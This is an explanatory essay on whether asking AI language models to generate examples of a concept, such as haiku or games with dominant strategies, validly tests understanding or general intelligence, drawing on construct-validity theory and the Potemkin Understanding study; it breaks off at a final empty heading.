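# Generating Examples of a Concept as a Test of General Intelligence in AI

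## What does a test by example generation ask, and what is inferred from it?

In an example-generation test, an AI system has to produce one or more instances of a concept, such as a pair of words that almost rhyme, a game in which one player has a best move whatever the other does, or a new handwritten character in the style of an alphabet the system has just seen. Someone then checks whether the instances are valid. Researchers often see success as a sign that the system understands the concept, and some also see it as a sign of general intelligence.

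Most of the systems that take such tests are language models. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text, its training data, to predict which words come next. Its developers then usually train it further to follow instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so that testers can compare models. In a held-out test, the testers keep the questions out of the training data, usually by never publishing them. This is meant to prevent contamination, which is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. A model can score well on contaminated items by repeating what it has stored. NIST, the US standards institute, announced a held-out testing programme in July 2026, in which developers volunteer their models for testing on data the developers cannot see.

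### One concept, four tasks

A concept here means a rule or category that determines whether any given item is an instance of it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the haiku, a short Japanese form of poetry, with the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth. The rule for haiku can be used to classify any poem, including those not yet written. Lincoln's birth year is a single fact that doesn't classify anything, so one question is enough to find out whether a person knows it.

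They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that assigns each piece of text relevant to the concept a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it does not. Only one interpretation, *f\**, is correct, and having the concept means having *f\**. A tester sees only a few values of *f* and has to infer the rest.

The experiment tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 from literature, nine from game theory and 11 from the psychology of biased judgement. The models did four tasks for each concept, and the haiku shows how the tasks differ.

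- **Define.** The model explains what a haiku is. The researchers' own short definition is a three-line poem with syllables in the pattern 5-7-5.
- **Classify.** The model reads a text and answers whether it is a true instance. For each literary concept there were five true instances and five false ones.
- **Generate under constraints.** The model writes a haiku that also meets a condition on theme, a condition on form and a condition on vocabulary. The researchers drew each condition at random from a list of twenty, which makes 8,000 possible combinations. If the draw were friendship, the first person and the word "friend", this would do: "Cold rain on the roof, / a friend pours tea and we wait / for the bus to come."
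- **Edit.** The model gets a haiku with a part missing and has to fill the gap so that the result is a haiku, or so that it is not. In the poem above, "ferry" in place of "bus" gives the last line a sixth syllable and breaks the pattern.

A tester can also demonstrate a concept without naming it. *PotARCin* (2026) applies a similar set of tasks to coloured-grid puzzles, where the model must work out the rule from a few worked examples. The model writes its definition as a runnable program, so a computer can check the definition as well as the examples.

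### Who or what does the scoring

Unlike a true-or-false question, a newly written poem has no answer key, so a program, a person or another model has to check afterwards whether it qualifies.

Programs check examples best when the rule is complete and exact. A strategy in a game is strictly dominant if it gives its player a higher payoff than every alternative, whatever the opponent does. Mancoridis and colleagues could therefore score game-theory answers with code that compares the numbers in the payoff table. Haiku are harder to check because a program that counts English syllables typically looks up each word in a pronouncing dictionary, and these dictionaries lack some words. In the haiku experiments of *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026), an estimator supplies the count for any missing word, and a wrong estimate can make the program reject a valid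 line or accept an invalid one.

A more serious problem is that the syllable count may be the wrong rule. The official definition in the Haiku Society of America's *Definitions of Haiku & Related Terms* (2004) describes a short poem whose images tie an experience of nature or the season to the human condition, and it specifies no syllable pattern. The Society's 1973 committee estimated that about 5% of classical Japanese haiku depart from the usual seventeen sounds. A strict 5-7-5 counter would reject those poems but pass doggerel, or a senryu, which has the same form as a haiku but pokes fun at human weakness. It would also pass output from the generator in *Constraint Tree Exploration*, which draws words from bins sorted by syllable count until each line has the right length.

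Human judges can apply the fuller concept. For the psychological biases, where no formula exists, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model for a text that showed two biases and avoided a third, and had professional psychologists vote on the results. A majority vote gives each text a single label even when the experts disagree, so a borderline case counts the same in the final score as an obvious one. The researchers graded the literary examples themselves, so their own expectations could have influenced the grades.

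Readers' impressions of a text are also related to their beliefs about who wrote it, even when the source is hidden. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026) gave 144 students at Japanese universities prize-winning haiku mixed with haiku by six models. Without knowing the sources, the students rated each poem on seven qualities, including how haiku-like its wording was, and guessed whether a person or a machine had written it. The ratings predicted fairly well which poems a student would take for human work (0.793 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but hardly predicted whether the student was right (0.505). The study's design doesn't show whether suspecting a machine led students to rate a poem lower or rating it low led them to suspect a machine.

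The same study shows how much two scoring methods can disagree. Its automatic check looked for the 5-7-5 pattern, counted in Japanese sound units, and for a word that marks the season. LLM-JP, a small Japanese model, passed every time, while OpenAI's far larger GPT-5 passed 91.7% of the time. But when students judged poems that had passed, they correctly told human from machine in 59% of cases when the machine was LLM-JP and 49% when it was GPT-5. Whether a haiku can be mistaken for a person's is a poor measure of its quality, but the difference does suggest that readers noticed something the check missed. The pass rates also need careful interpretation, because the researchers generated the poems line by line to keep the form consistent.

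Another language model is the cheapest judge of open-ended text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists known faults of such judges, including favouring an answer because of its position or length, or because the judge wrote it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, found that when strong models graded answers without a reference answer, more than 80% of their mistakes were wrong answers marked as correct, which pushes scores up. When one judge was given the reference answer, its agreement with the true grades on mathematics problems rose from 0.72 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement.

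An example-generation test can seldom use this fix, because a request for a haiku, for example, has no single right answer to serve as the reference. Adding a second judge from another company also helps less than one might hope. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work on more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers. It is better to check the property with a program wherever possible. Chandak and colleagues give the example of asking for a network that contains a loop. A program can easily find the loop, but matching the network to a stored one is harder because the same network can be drawn in many ways.

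*SEMBENCH* (Zubillaga, Perez and colleagues, 2026) grades examples indirectly. The model is given a word with several meanings and the dictionary definition of one of them, and writes a sentence that uses the word in that sense. It is then given the sentence without the original definition and writes its own definition of the word. A program that measures similarity of meaning compares this new definition with the original and with the definition of another sense of the word, and the model scores if the original is closer. The test costs little and needs no human grader, but random choice would be correct half the time, and a model could pass by putting the definition in its sentence. The ranking of models in English agreed closely with the ranking from an older test of word meaning (a correlation of 0.93). This agreement is limited as independent support because the researchers also ran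 the older test by having models write definitions and comparing them with the same program.

### Why testers ask for examples

Much of the appeal of asking a model to write an example is that it has no options to compare. In a multiple-choice test, the right answer is on the page and may stand out for reasons unrelated to the question. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an item whose correct option, a soda can, is the only drink on the list. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose among the options of popular benchmarks without showing it the questions. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used test with ten options per question, it was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% for chance.

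The chance of passing by a lucky guess depends on the request. A random string of words will almost never be a Shakespearean sonnet, but some requests are easier to meet by chance. Suppose a tester asks for a game with two players and two actions each, in which Player 1 has a strictly dominant strategy. If a system fills the payoff table with random numbers, no two of them equal, it will succeed half the time, because Player 1's better action against one of the opponent's actions has an even chance of also being better against the other. Requiring a dominant strategy for both players lowers the chance to a quarter, and fixing some of the payoffs in advance can lower it further.

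Constraints also make it harder for a model to answer from memory. According to *GhazalBench* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two DeepSeek models can continue Shakespeare's sonnets word for word with high accuracy, so a model asked only for a sonnet could recite one of his. This is much harder to do if the sonnet must be about a hobby and include the word "gravity". Because many answers are correct, the tester does not have to write any beforehand and can make new test items with little effort. Zubillaga and colleagues built 1,000 items for each of three languages from dictionary definitions, with no stored example sentences for Spanish or Basque.

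### From examples to concepts, and from concepts to intelligence

People act on such scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) is written for developers, organisations that deploy AI and outside evaluators, and notes that evaluation reports also inform purchases. Regulators, too, need to know what a system can do before deciding what to require of it. Overestimating a system's abilities can lead people to give it work it cannot do or to restrict it when it is harmless, while underestimating them can leave a dangerous ability without safeguards or keep a useful system off the market. Guidance on running tests does not settle how to interpret the results. For example, NAAIMES (2026), in a best-practice document hosted by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, puts interpretation out of scope.

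Interpreting an example-generation test involves two inferences. The first is that a system that produces valid examples has the concept. Teachers often make this inference about pupils, and Mancoridis and colleagues explain that it usually works because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. Someone who thinks the haiku pattern is 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a poem or two will expose the mistake. If a model's errors are scattered differently, a few good poems are much weaker evidence that the next one will be good. The inference also fails if the scorer was wrong, if the model recalled the poem rather than composing it, or if it can write only one safe kind of haiku and would get other kinds wrong. The clearest sign of failure would be a model that writes valid haiku but cannot recognise or repair one.

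People disagree about how much consistency a test should demand. Mancoridis and colleagues found models that defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it, a pattern they consider foreign to human understanding. A critic on the forum LessWrong replies in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* that people also have a gap between stating a rule and applying it, though perhaps a smaller one. The objection has force, and it means that failures need careful interpretation as well as successes, since a poet who miscounts one line has not lost the concept of a haiku. The issue is construct validity, which is whether a score measures the ability that testers take it to measure.

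The other inference goes from "this system has these concepts" to "this system is generally intelligent". It can fail even if every example is valid and the system does have every concept. The 32 concepts of Mancoridis and colleagues come from three fields, have established names and definitions, and can all be handled in text. A system might master all 32 through long exposure and still be unable to learn a new concept that was absent from its training data. It might also succeed through many separate skills, each of which its developers had trained for that type of test. Statistics can support a more modest inference, from a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark to its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which NIST distinguishes in its report AI 800-3. A claim of general intelligence also covers dissimilar questions, and a sample of haiku and payoff tables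 provides no estimate of accuracy on those.

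## When is a benchmark a valid measure of an ability?

A benchmark is a valid measure of an ability if it has construct validity. Psychologists developed this idea for traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly and no single behaviour measures satisfactorily. A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term in the early 1950s, while deciding what test developers should investigate before publishing a test. Psychologists have since given three main accounts of what makes a test valid, and each would require different evidence for a claim about an AI system.

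### A network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), two members of the committee, set out the original account in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.) That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But anyone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition, which would also make failing an exam upsetting.

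So they imagine further results. The scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, 0.55 with how much painful shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims. A measure of ambition should correlate with career aims, so it becomes hard to believe that the test measures ambition.

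On this account a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the system of laws that connects it to other constructs and to things people can observe. A test measures the construct if its scores behave as the network predicts. When a prediction fails, the test, the network or the experiment may be at fault, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Researchers who then change the network have to collect new data, because otherwise they could adjust it to fit any result.

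Validity is a matter of degree, and researchers can sometimes put bounds on it. The square of the correlation between two sets of scores gives the share of the variation in one that goes with variation in the other. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for some creativity, a tentative lower bound for the share that reflects creativity is 36%, and the true share would be between 36% and 84%.

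Under this account, anyone who says that an AI benchmark measures reasoning would have to state which other scores should rise with scores on that benchmark and which should not, and then test enough models to check.

### An argument for an interpretation

Messick (1995) argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of how people interpret a test's scores, not of the test itself. A rhyming test might therefore be valid evidence that a model can write greeting card verses but poor evidence that it understands the sounds of English.

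Messick describes two ways an interpretation of test scores can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out important parts of the ability. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the ability raises or lowers the scores. A history test written in difficult prose underestimates what weak readers know about history. A sight-reading test gives a musician too high a score if they have already practised the piece, and contamination inflates a language model's score in the same way. Messick also treats the social consequences of testing as evidence about validity. Harm to the people affected counts against validity if it comes from one of these two faults, but if the test described those people correctly, Messick regards the harm as a problem for social policy.

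Testers can't tell from a list of faults which ones to look for first. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the literature gave more guidance on how to collect evidence than on which evidence a particular case needs. The remedy is to spell out the proposed interpretation and use its details to decide which evidence to collect. Testers who work this way usually divide the argument into four steps: from the performance to a score, from the score to performance on similar tasks, from there to performance outside the test, and from there to a decision.

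The argument can still omit something. Messick's example is Kane's analysis of a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus. The analysis covers seven assumptions but doesn't examine the practice of adding up the marks, which lets strength in some algebra skills hide weakness in others. An average over many concepts has the same drawback. Two models could both score 70%, one by doing fairly well on every concept and the other by doing perfectly on poetry and very poorly on game theory.

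### An ability that causes the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject both approaches. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. Correlation is not enough. For example, the loudness of thunder correlates with the brightness of lightning because both depend on the same electrical discharge and how far away it is, but a microphone that records the thunder does not measure light.

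Making validity depend on current theory also has odd results. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. *The End of Construct Validity* (2009) points out that, under construct validity theory, interpretations of phlogiston measurements were valid until chemists gave up phlogiston theory. On the causal account, they were never valid, because there was no phlogiston to measure.

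For a language model, the causal account would require evidence about what happens inside it. To show that a test measures knowledge of rhyme, for example, researchers would have to find an internal feature that tracks how words sound. They would also have to show that differences in that feature, either between models or after altering one model, cause differences in the scores.

### Which account suits language models?

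In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2026) argues for nomological networks and objects that the causal account requires too much. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Research on the internal workings of models has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris or the addition of numbers. The argument-based account has a different weakness: it offers detailed guidance on justifying conclusions from a score but little on what "reasoning" means. Freiesleben notes that Kane accepts that conclusions about theoretical constructs typically need a network to support them.

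Borsboom and colleagues objected that psychology's networks are too sparse to single out one construct. Freiesleben replies that this is a practical difficulty, and a smaller one for AI. Few people will sit through tests of 20 different abilities, but researchers can run as many as they want on a model.

In the proposal, researchers first write down a network, then build a benchmark for each narrow task in it, check whether scores across many models are related as the network predicts, and resolve any conflicts. For reasoning, Freiesleben would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities. It places narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and one general factor at the top. Starting from a human theory keeps the word "reasoning" close to its ordinary meaning.

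The proposal's biggest difficulty is how to interpret results that don't match the human pattern. Some studies have found models that score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, although the two abilities go together in people. That could mean that the benchmarks are bad or that the theory of human abilities doesn't fit machines. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because the field has so little experience of validating them. But a researcher who always blamed the benchmarks could keep the theory whatever the results were.

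The causal account is also stronger than Freiesleben allows. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so two benchmarks can correlate across models even if they measure quite different things. Experiments on a model's internals could show whether they do, and researchers can alter one part of a model and ask it the same question again, which they can rarely do with a person. If they can find the mechanism for addition, they may be able to find one for rhyme. It seems reasonable to ask for causal evidence for concepts that narrow, even if nobody yet knows how to provide it for reasoning in general.

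The best argument for Messick's and Kane's approach is that it requires more evidence for more ambitious claims. A publisher who wants a model to write verses for greetings cards needs evidence about that task, not a theory of intelligence or a map of the model's circuits. The approach also shows where a modest claim becomes an ambitious one. Some philosophers treat the three accounts as complementary, and that seems right for example-generation tests. An explicit argument shows which steps need support, and the step from scores to an ability needs support from a pattern of correlations, a causal experiment or both.

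### Five kinds of evidence

Testers often describe the main kinds of evidence that a test is valid as separate types of validity. A test has face validity if it looks like a measure of the ability, as a set of school word problems looks like a test of mathematical reasoning. This is the weakest kind of evidence, because the way a question looks doesn't show how a model arrived at the answer.

Content validity means that the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because AIME doesn't allow calculators, its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score is little evidence of how well a model handles harder numbers.

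A benchmark has criterion validity when its scores agree with an outcome that matters outside the test. An office that picks a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score should check, as Freiesleben recommends, whether models with higher reasoning scores fill in the forms better.

A measure has convergent validity when it agrees with other measures of the same ability. For example, the results of Zubillaga and colleagues' sentence-writing test closely matched those of the older test of word meaning, but this is a weak example because the two tests shared much of their method.

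Discriminant validity is a lack of agreement with measures of different abilities. Freiesleben's network predicts that reasoning and emotional intelligence are unrelated. If a "reasoning" benchmark ranked models in the same order as a test of emotional intelligence, it might be measuring something that both tests require, such as following instructions. Psychologists often check convergent and discriminant validity together, in a table of correlations between several abilities, each tested by several methods.

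### What 445 benchmarks did

Bean and colleagues examined how often the makers of language-model benchmarks provide such evidence. They searched 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found 2,189 that matched their keywords. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then narrowed these to 522 that it judged to introduce a benchmark for text or images. In a check on 50 articles, the model kept eight of the nine that people would have kept, along with two that people would have discarded. Finally, 29 experts read the remaining articles and accepted 445.

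The experts answered the same questions about each article: what ability it set out to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored the answers and what it claimed.

| What the reviewers found | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of the ability | 22% |
| A definition, but of something with no agreed meaning | 48% of those with a definition |
| No complete real-world tasks | over 90% |
| Items chosen at least partly because they were easy to obtain | 39% |
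| Items taken at least partly from earlier benchmarks | 43% |
| No statistical test or estimate of uncertainty | 84% |
| No evidence offered for construct validity | 47% |
| No comparison with benchmarks of similar abilities | 65% |

These shares are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some rows are not always faults. An artificial task can isolate an ability better than a real one, and researchers who study harmlessness cannot prevent disagreement about what the word means. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and anything after 2024.

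Surprisingly few articles made claims that went beyond their own definition of the ability. The reviewers recorded 18 such cases, against 435 in which the claims and the definition matched. More often, the definition was vague or disputed, or nothing connected it to the tasks. A reader who takes "reasoning" in the everyday sense can then be misled even by an article whose claims match its definition.

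Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability, keep other abilities from affecting the score, choose items that represent the whole range of the task, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the models' errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures that ability.

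Bean and colleagues demonstrate their list on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Its makers wrote new questions and defined the task clearly, but they did not analyse errors or keep a secret set of questions. Models later did markedly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because the originals had leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for school mathematics, but that its makers should have been clearer about how far it measures logical reasoning.

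### From slant rhymes to understanding rhyme

Kane's method works well on a small claim, such as "This model writes valid slant rhymes, so it understands rhyme." One common definition of a slant rhyme is a pair of words that end in the same consonant sound after different vowels, such as "bridge" and "grudge." To conclude from a test score that the model understands rhyme, a tester needs roughly the following premises.

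1. The definition captures what people mean by a slant rhyme. *Needs evidence, or at least a defence, because some poets also count words that share only a vowel.*
2. The scorer passed most of the model's pairs. *The test record shows this.*
3. The scorer passes a pair only if it fits the definition. *Needs evidence.*
4. The model worked the pairs out and did not recall them from a list. *Needs evidence.*
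5. The model would do about as well on the full range of requests for slant rhymes. *Needs evidence.*
6. It would also do well at recognising, explaining and repairing them. *Needs evidence.*
7. Its success depends on how the words sound. *Needs evidence.*
8. Anything of which premises 5 to 7 are true understands rhyme. *A claim about the meaning of "understands rhyme", which needs an argument more than an experiment.*

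The test supplies only the second premise. The seventh is easy to overlook, because a model that learns from text could find many slant rhymes by their spelling. "Love" and "move", for example, are a slant rhyme and have the same ending on the page. A better test would include pairs whose spelling is misleading. "Laugh" and "roof" are a slant rhyme although their endings are spelled differently, while "cough" and "bough" end in the same letters but are not a slant rhyme. A model that accepted the second pair and rejected the first would be relying on spelling. Success on such pairs would still be indirect evidence, since the model could have learned pronunciations from dictionaries, and people will disagree about whether that counts as knowing how words sound.

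The last premise is the weakest. Slant rhyme is only one kind of rhyme, and a person who understands rhyme also knows full rhymes, hears which syllable carries the stress and can tell when a rhyme is forced. In Messick's terms, the test underrepresents the construct. The tester could add tasks that cover the rest of the ability or make a narrower claim. The claim "This model can usually produce slant rhymes on request" depends only on the first three premises and the fifth.

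### Can a benchmark do without a hidden ability?

Many people who build AI systems would say that only the shorter claim is worth making. In their view, a benchmark is a sample of tasks, and its score is useful if it predicts performance on more tasks of the same kind. This doesn't require assuming a hidden ability. The psychologist Anne Anastasi took a similar position in 1950, in a passage that Cronbach and Meehl quote. She wrote that a test could be validated only against a specific criterion, and that claiming it measured anything more was "pure speculation".

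This is good advice for many purposes. Testers who follow it don't have to argue about whether machines understand things, and a buyer who needs a model for one well-defined job loses nothing by following it. Even then, the sample has to be representative. A benchmark of competition problems with convenient numbers will not predict performance on company accounts, though both consist of arithmetic.

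Cronbach and Meehl answered that people who use tests seldom have a single, well-defined purpose. A counsellor has to judge how someone will behave in new and sometimes unique situations, where nobody has measured how behaviour correlates with the test. The counsellor can say something about those situations from general knowledge about anxiety, but not from the test's correlation with sweating palms alone. Cronbach and Meehl also thought it wrong to dismiss an inference from a whole pattern of correlations as speculation.

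The same reply applies even more strongly to claims of general intelligence, because they cover even tasks nobody has thought of yet. Anyone who thinks a score predicts performance only on similar items has to give up either that view or the claim of general intelligence.

Making the benchmark bigger does not solve the problem. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite dataset can stand for "general" ability. Their title refers to a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. They object to researchers treating ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as measures of general progress in vision and language. Particular people assembled each dataset from particular material, and what they left out still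 matters, however broadly the dataset is labelled.

A finite benchmark can still support broad conclusions. Pollsters learn about millions of voters from a sample of a thousand because they can say who the voters are and draw from them at random. Nobody has a list of all possible intellectual tasks, so the makers of a benchmark of "everything" are sampling from a population they cannot describe. Tests of human intelligence are finite too, and psychologists justify their broader conclusions with decades of results on how people's scores relate to each other and to life outside the test. A model may have reached the same score in a different way, so researchers would have to establish the corresponding relations for models before drawing the same conclusions.

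## Do models that can explain a concept produce valid examples of it?

In the best-known experiment on this question, Mancoridis and colleagues found that seven language models from 2024 and early 2025 defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, however, the models failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met added conditions. The researchers conclude that exams written for people can give misleading results when models take them, because a model may be wrong in ways that no person would be.

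### Why an exam that works for people may fail for models

A game theory exam has perhaps twenty questions, but a student who passes it can usually answer thousands of others. Mancoridis and colleagues explain why with a few definitions. Let *X* be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples of it. As before, an interpretation *f* marks each text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f\** is the correct one. Let *H* be the set of interpretations that people actually hold, which contains *f\** and a limited number of common misinterpretations.

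A keystone set is a set of texts *S* that exposes all of those mistakes. Formally, if *f* is in *H* and *f*(*x*) = *f\**(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f\**. The set must also be minimal, so removing any text from it would leave some mistake undetected.

Suppose a haiku is any 5-7-5 poem and people misunderstand this in only two ways. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others accept any three short lines.

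| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem about rain | 5-8-5 poem | 4-6-4 poem | 5-7-5 poem about the sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle line has eight syllables | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any three short lines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5-7-5, but never about the sea | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself, because people with either misunderstanding would accept it and people who understand the concept would reject it. The rain poem and the 4-6-4 poem form a keystone set only together, because each exposes one of the two misunderstandings.

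The last row is an interpretation that no person would hold but a model might. A model with this interpretation would pass either keystone set and then reject a valid haiku about the sea. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. A model has it if *f*(*x*) = *f\**(*x*) for every *x* in a keystone set but *f* ≠ *f\**. A potemkin is any *x* for which *f*(*x*) ≠ *f\**(*x*), such as the haiku above.

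Keystones are valid tests for models if the set of interpretations that models can hold, *M*, is the same as *H*. A model that passes then has an interpretation in *H* that agrees with *f\** on the whole keystone set. By the definition of a keystone set, that interpretation must be *f\**. The proof would also work if *M* were only a part of *H*. The test is invalid if a model can hold an interpretation outside *H* that is right on every keystone question but wrong somewhere else.

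Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model's exam score predicts its score on more questions from the same source. But people seldom need a model to answer more exam questions, and the score is evidence of how well it will do other tasks only if the model has no potemkins.

The definitions are stricter than everyday ideas of understanding, because a single wrong answer anywhere in *X* makes *f* different from *f\**. A function also gives the same answer every time, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and may answer differently on a second attempt. Researchers therefore have to measure how often a model answers incorrectly and decide how many errors are too many.

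### The benchmark

The researchers used definitions as keystones, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. They asked each of the seven models to define each of the 32 concepts and graded the 224 definitions themselves. To pass, a definition of a Shakespearean sonnet had to include the rhyme scheme and the use of iambic pentameter throughout the poem. About 211 of the definitions were correct.

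The models then had to use the concepts. For the classification task, the literary examples came from the researchers and from poetry competitions too recent to be in the training data, and economics PhD students wrote the games. The examples of psychological biases were 40 posts from r/AmIOverreacting, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting to a quarrel or a worry. Three psychologists decided by majority vote whether the writer of each post showed each of two biases.

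In the generation task, each model gave one response per concept, for a total of 224. The editing task produced 791 responses, 630 of them about game theory, where a program could do the grading. The overall editing result therefore mostly reflects performance on game theory.

The table gives each model's results for the concepts it had defined correctly.

| Model | Classifying, as published | Classifying, share wrong | Generating, share wrong | Editing, share wrong |
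|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All models | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report classification scores as twice the error rate. Random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions wrong on average, so a score of 1 means no better than guessing. They did not double the figures in the other two columns, because an open-ended answer has no fixed chance of being right by luck.

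The doubling makes sense if a model knows the answers to some questions and guesses the rest, because a model that is wrong 27.5% of the time must then be guessing on 55% of the questions. But a model can also be wrong for a systematic reason, such as saying yes too readily, and in that case the 55% doesn't describe anything it did. The doubling also makes classifying look harder than generating in the published figures (0.55 against 0.40), even though the models gave a smaller share of wrong answers when classifying (27.5% against 40%).

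The overall classification result of 0.44 in the main table of Mancoridis and colleagues' conference paper is probably a misprint. The seven models' results in that table average 0.55, which is also the figure in the paper's appendix.

Small differences between the models' failure rates are unreliable because each model generated at most 32 examples that counted, which gives each rate a standard error of eight or nine percentage points. The 15-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o could easily be chance, but the 39-point gap between Claude and Qwen2-VL is too large for that.

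The results also can't show whether being able to define a concept helps a model use it. The models defined nearly everything correctly, so these figures are close to their overall error rates, and the 13 or so wrong definitions are too few for a comparison.

### The results depend on the field

The overall figures hide large differences between the three fields. This table averages the seven models' error rates, without the doubling.

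| Field | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were best at recognising examples in game theory but worst at producing them there, and the reverse was true for psychological biases. This pattern makes sense given what the tasks required, though it would be strange if both tasks measured only how well a model had grasped the concept.

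In game theory, the models had to meet exact numerical conditions. One prompt requires a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium in which Player 1 takes action A with probability 0.3 and action B with probability 0.7. In such an equilibrium, players choose at random, with probabilities that neither has any reason to change. Player 1's probabilities must give Player 2's two actions the same average payoff. So if the payoff from Player 2's first action is 7 higher than from the second when Player 1 plays A, it must be 3 lower when Player 1 plays B, because 0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3. A model could fail through an arithmetic error alone or through a mistake about the concept, such as adjusting the wrong player's payoffs, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

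At least one of the conditions looks impossible to meet. The condition listed for symmetric games requires every number in the table to be unique, counting both players' payoffs together. But a symmetric game gives both players the same payoff when they choose the same action, so some numbers have to appear twice. If the grading program enforced the condition as written, no answer could have passed. The program may have applied a looser rule, though, and symmetric games are only one of the nine game theory concepts.

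A model that writes about a psychological bias can invent a clear case. To illustrate the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing with something only because of what one has already spent on it, the model can describe someone who sits through a terrible film because the ticket was expensive. Classifying a real Reddit post is harder. In one post, a 19-year-old man worries because his girlfriend hides her phone from him, and the psychologists had to decide whether he showed naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people act from selfish motives. Reasonable people could disagree about that, so some of the model answers counted as errors may be defensible.

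The literary results also count failures that have nothing to do with the concept. A prompt could require a paradox without adjectives, or an analogy in which every sentence starts with a verb. A model that wrote a good paradox containing an adjective therefore failed the task.

### Would a longer exam help?

Mancoridis and colleagues accept that one correct definition may not be enough to show understanding. A teacher might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before believing that the student understands it. The researchers therefore simulated larger keystone sets, which required a model to define the concept and correctly answer up to four classification questions. They counted the concept as understood if the model then answered ten more questions correctly.

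Models that did better than chance reached this standard for an average of 19% of concepts with the definition alone and 40% with four classification questions added. Mancoridis and colleagues call the improvement modest and see it as a sign that a longer exam would not solve the problem.

That conclusion depends on a demanding standard, which is getting ten questions right in a row. Someone who answers each question correctly 91% of the time, independently of the others, will do this only about 39% of the time. At 85%, the chance is about 20%. So the simulated improvement is roughly equivalent to accuracy rising from 85% to 91%, and few teachers would say that a pupil who scored 91% had only an illusion of understanding. The simulation also had only ten labelled examples for each literary and game theory concept. The largest keystone set and the ten further questions together require 14,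 so the simulation must have used some examples more than once.

### What a valid example adds

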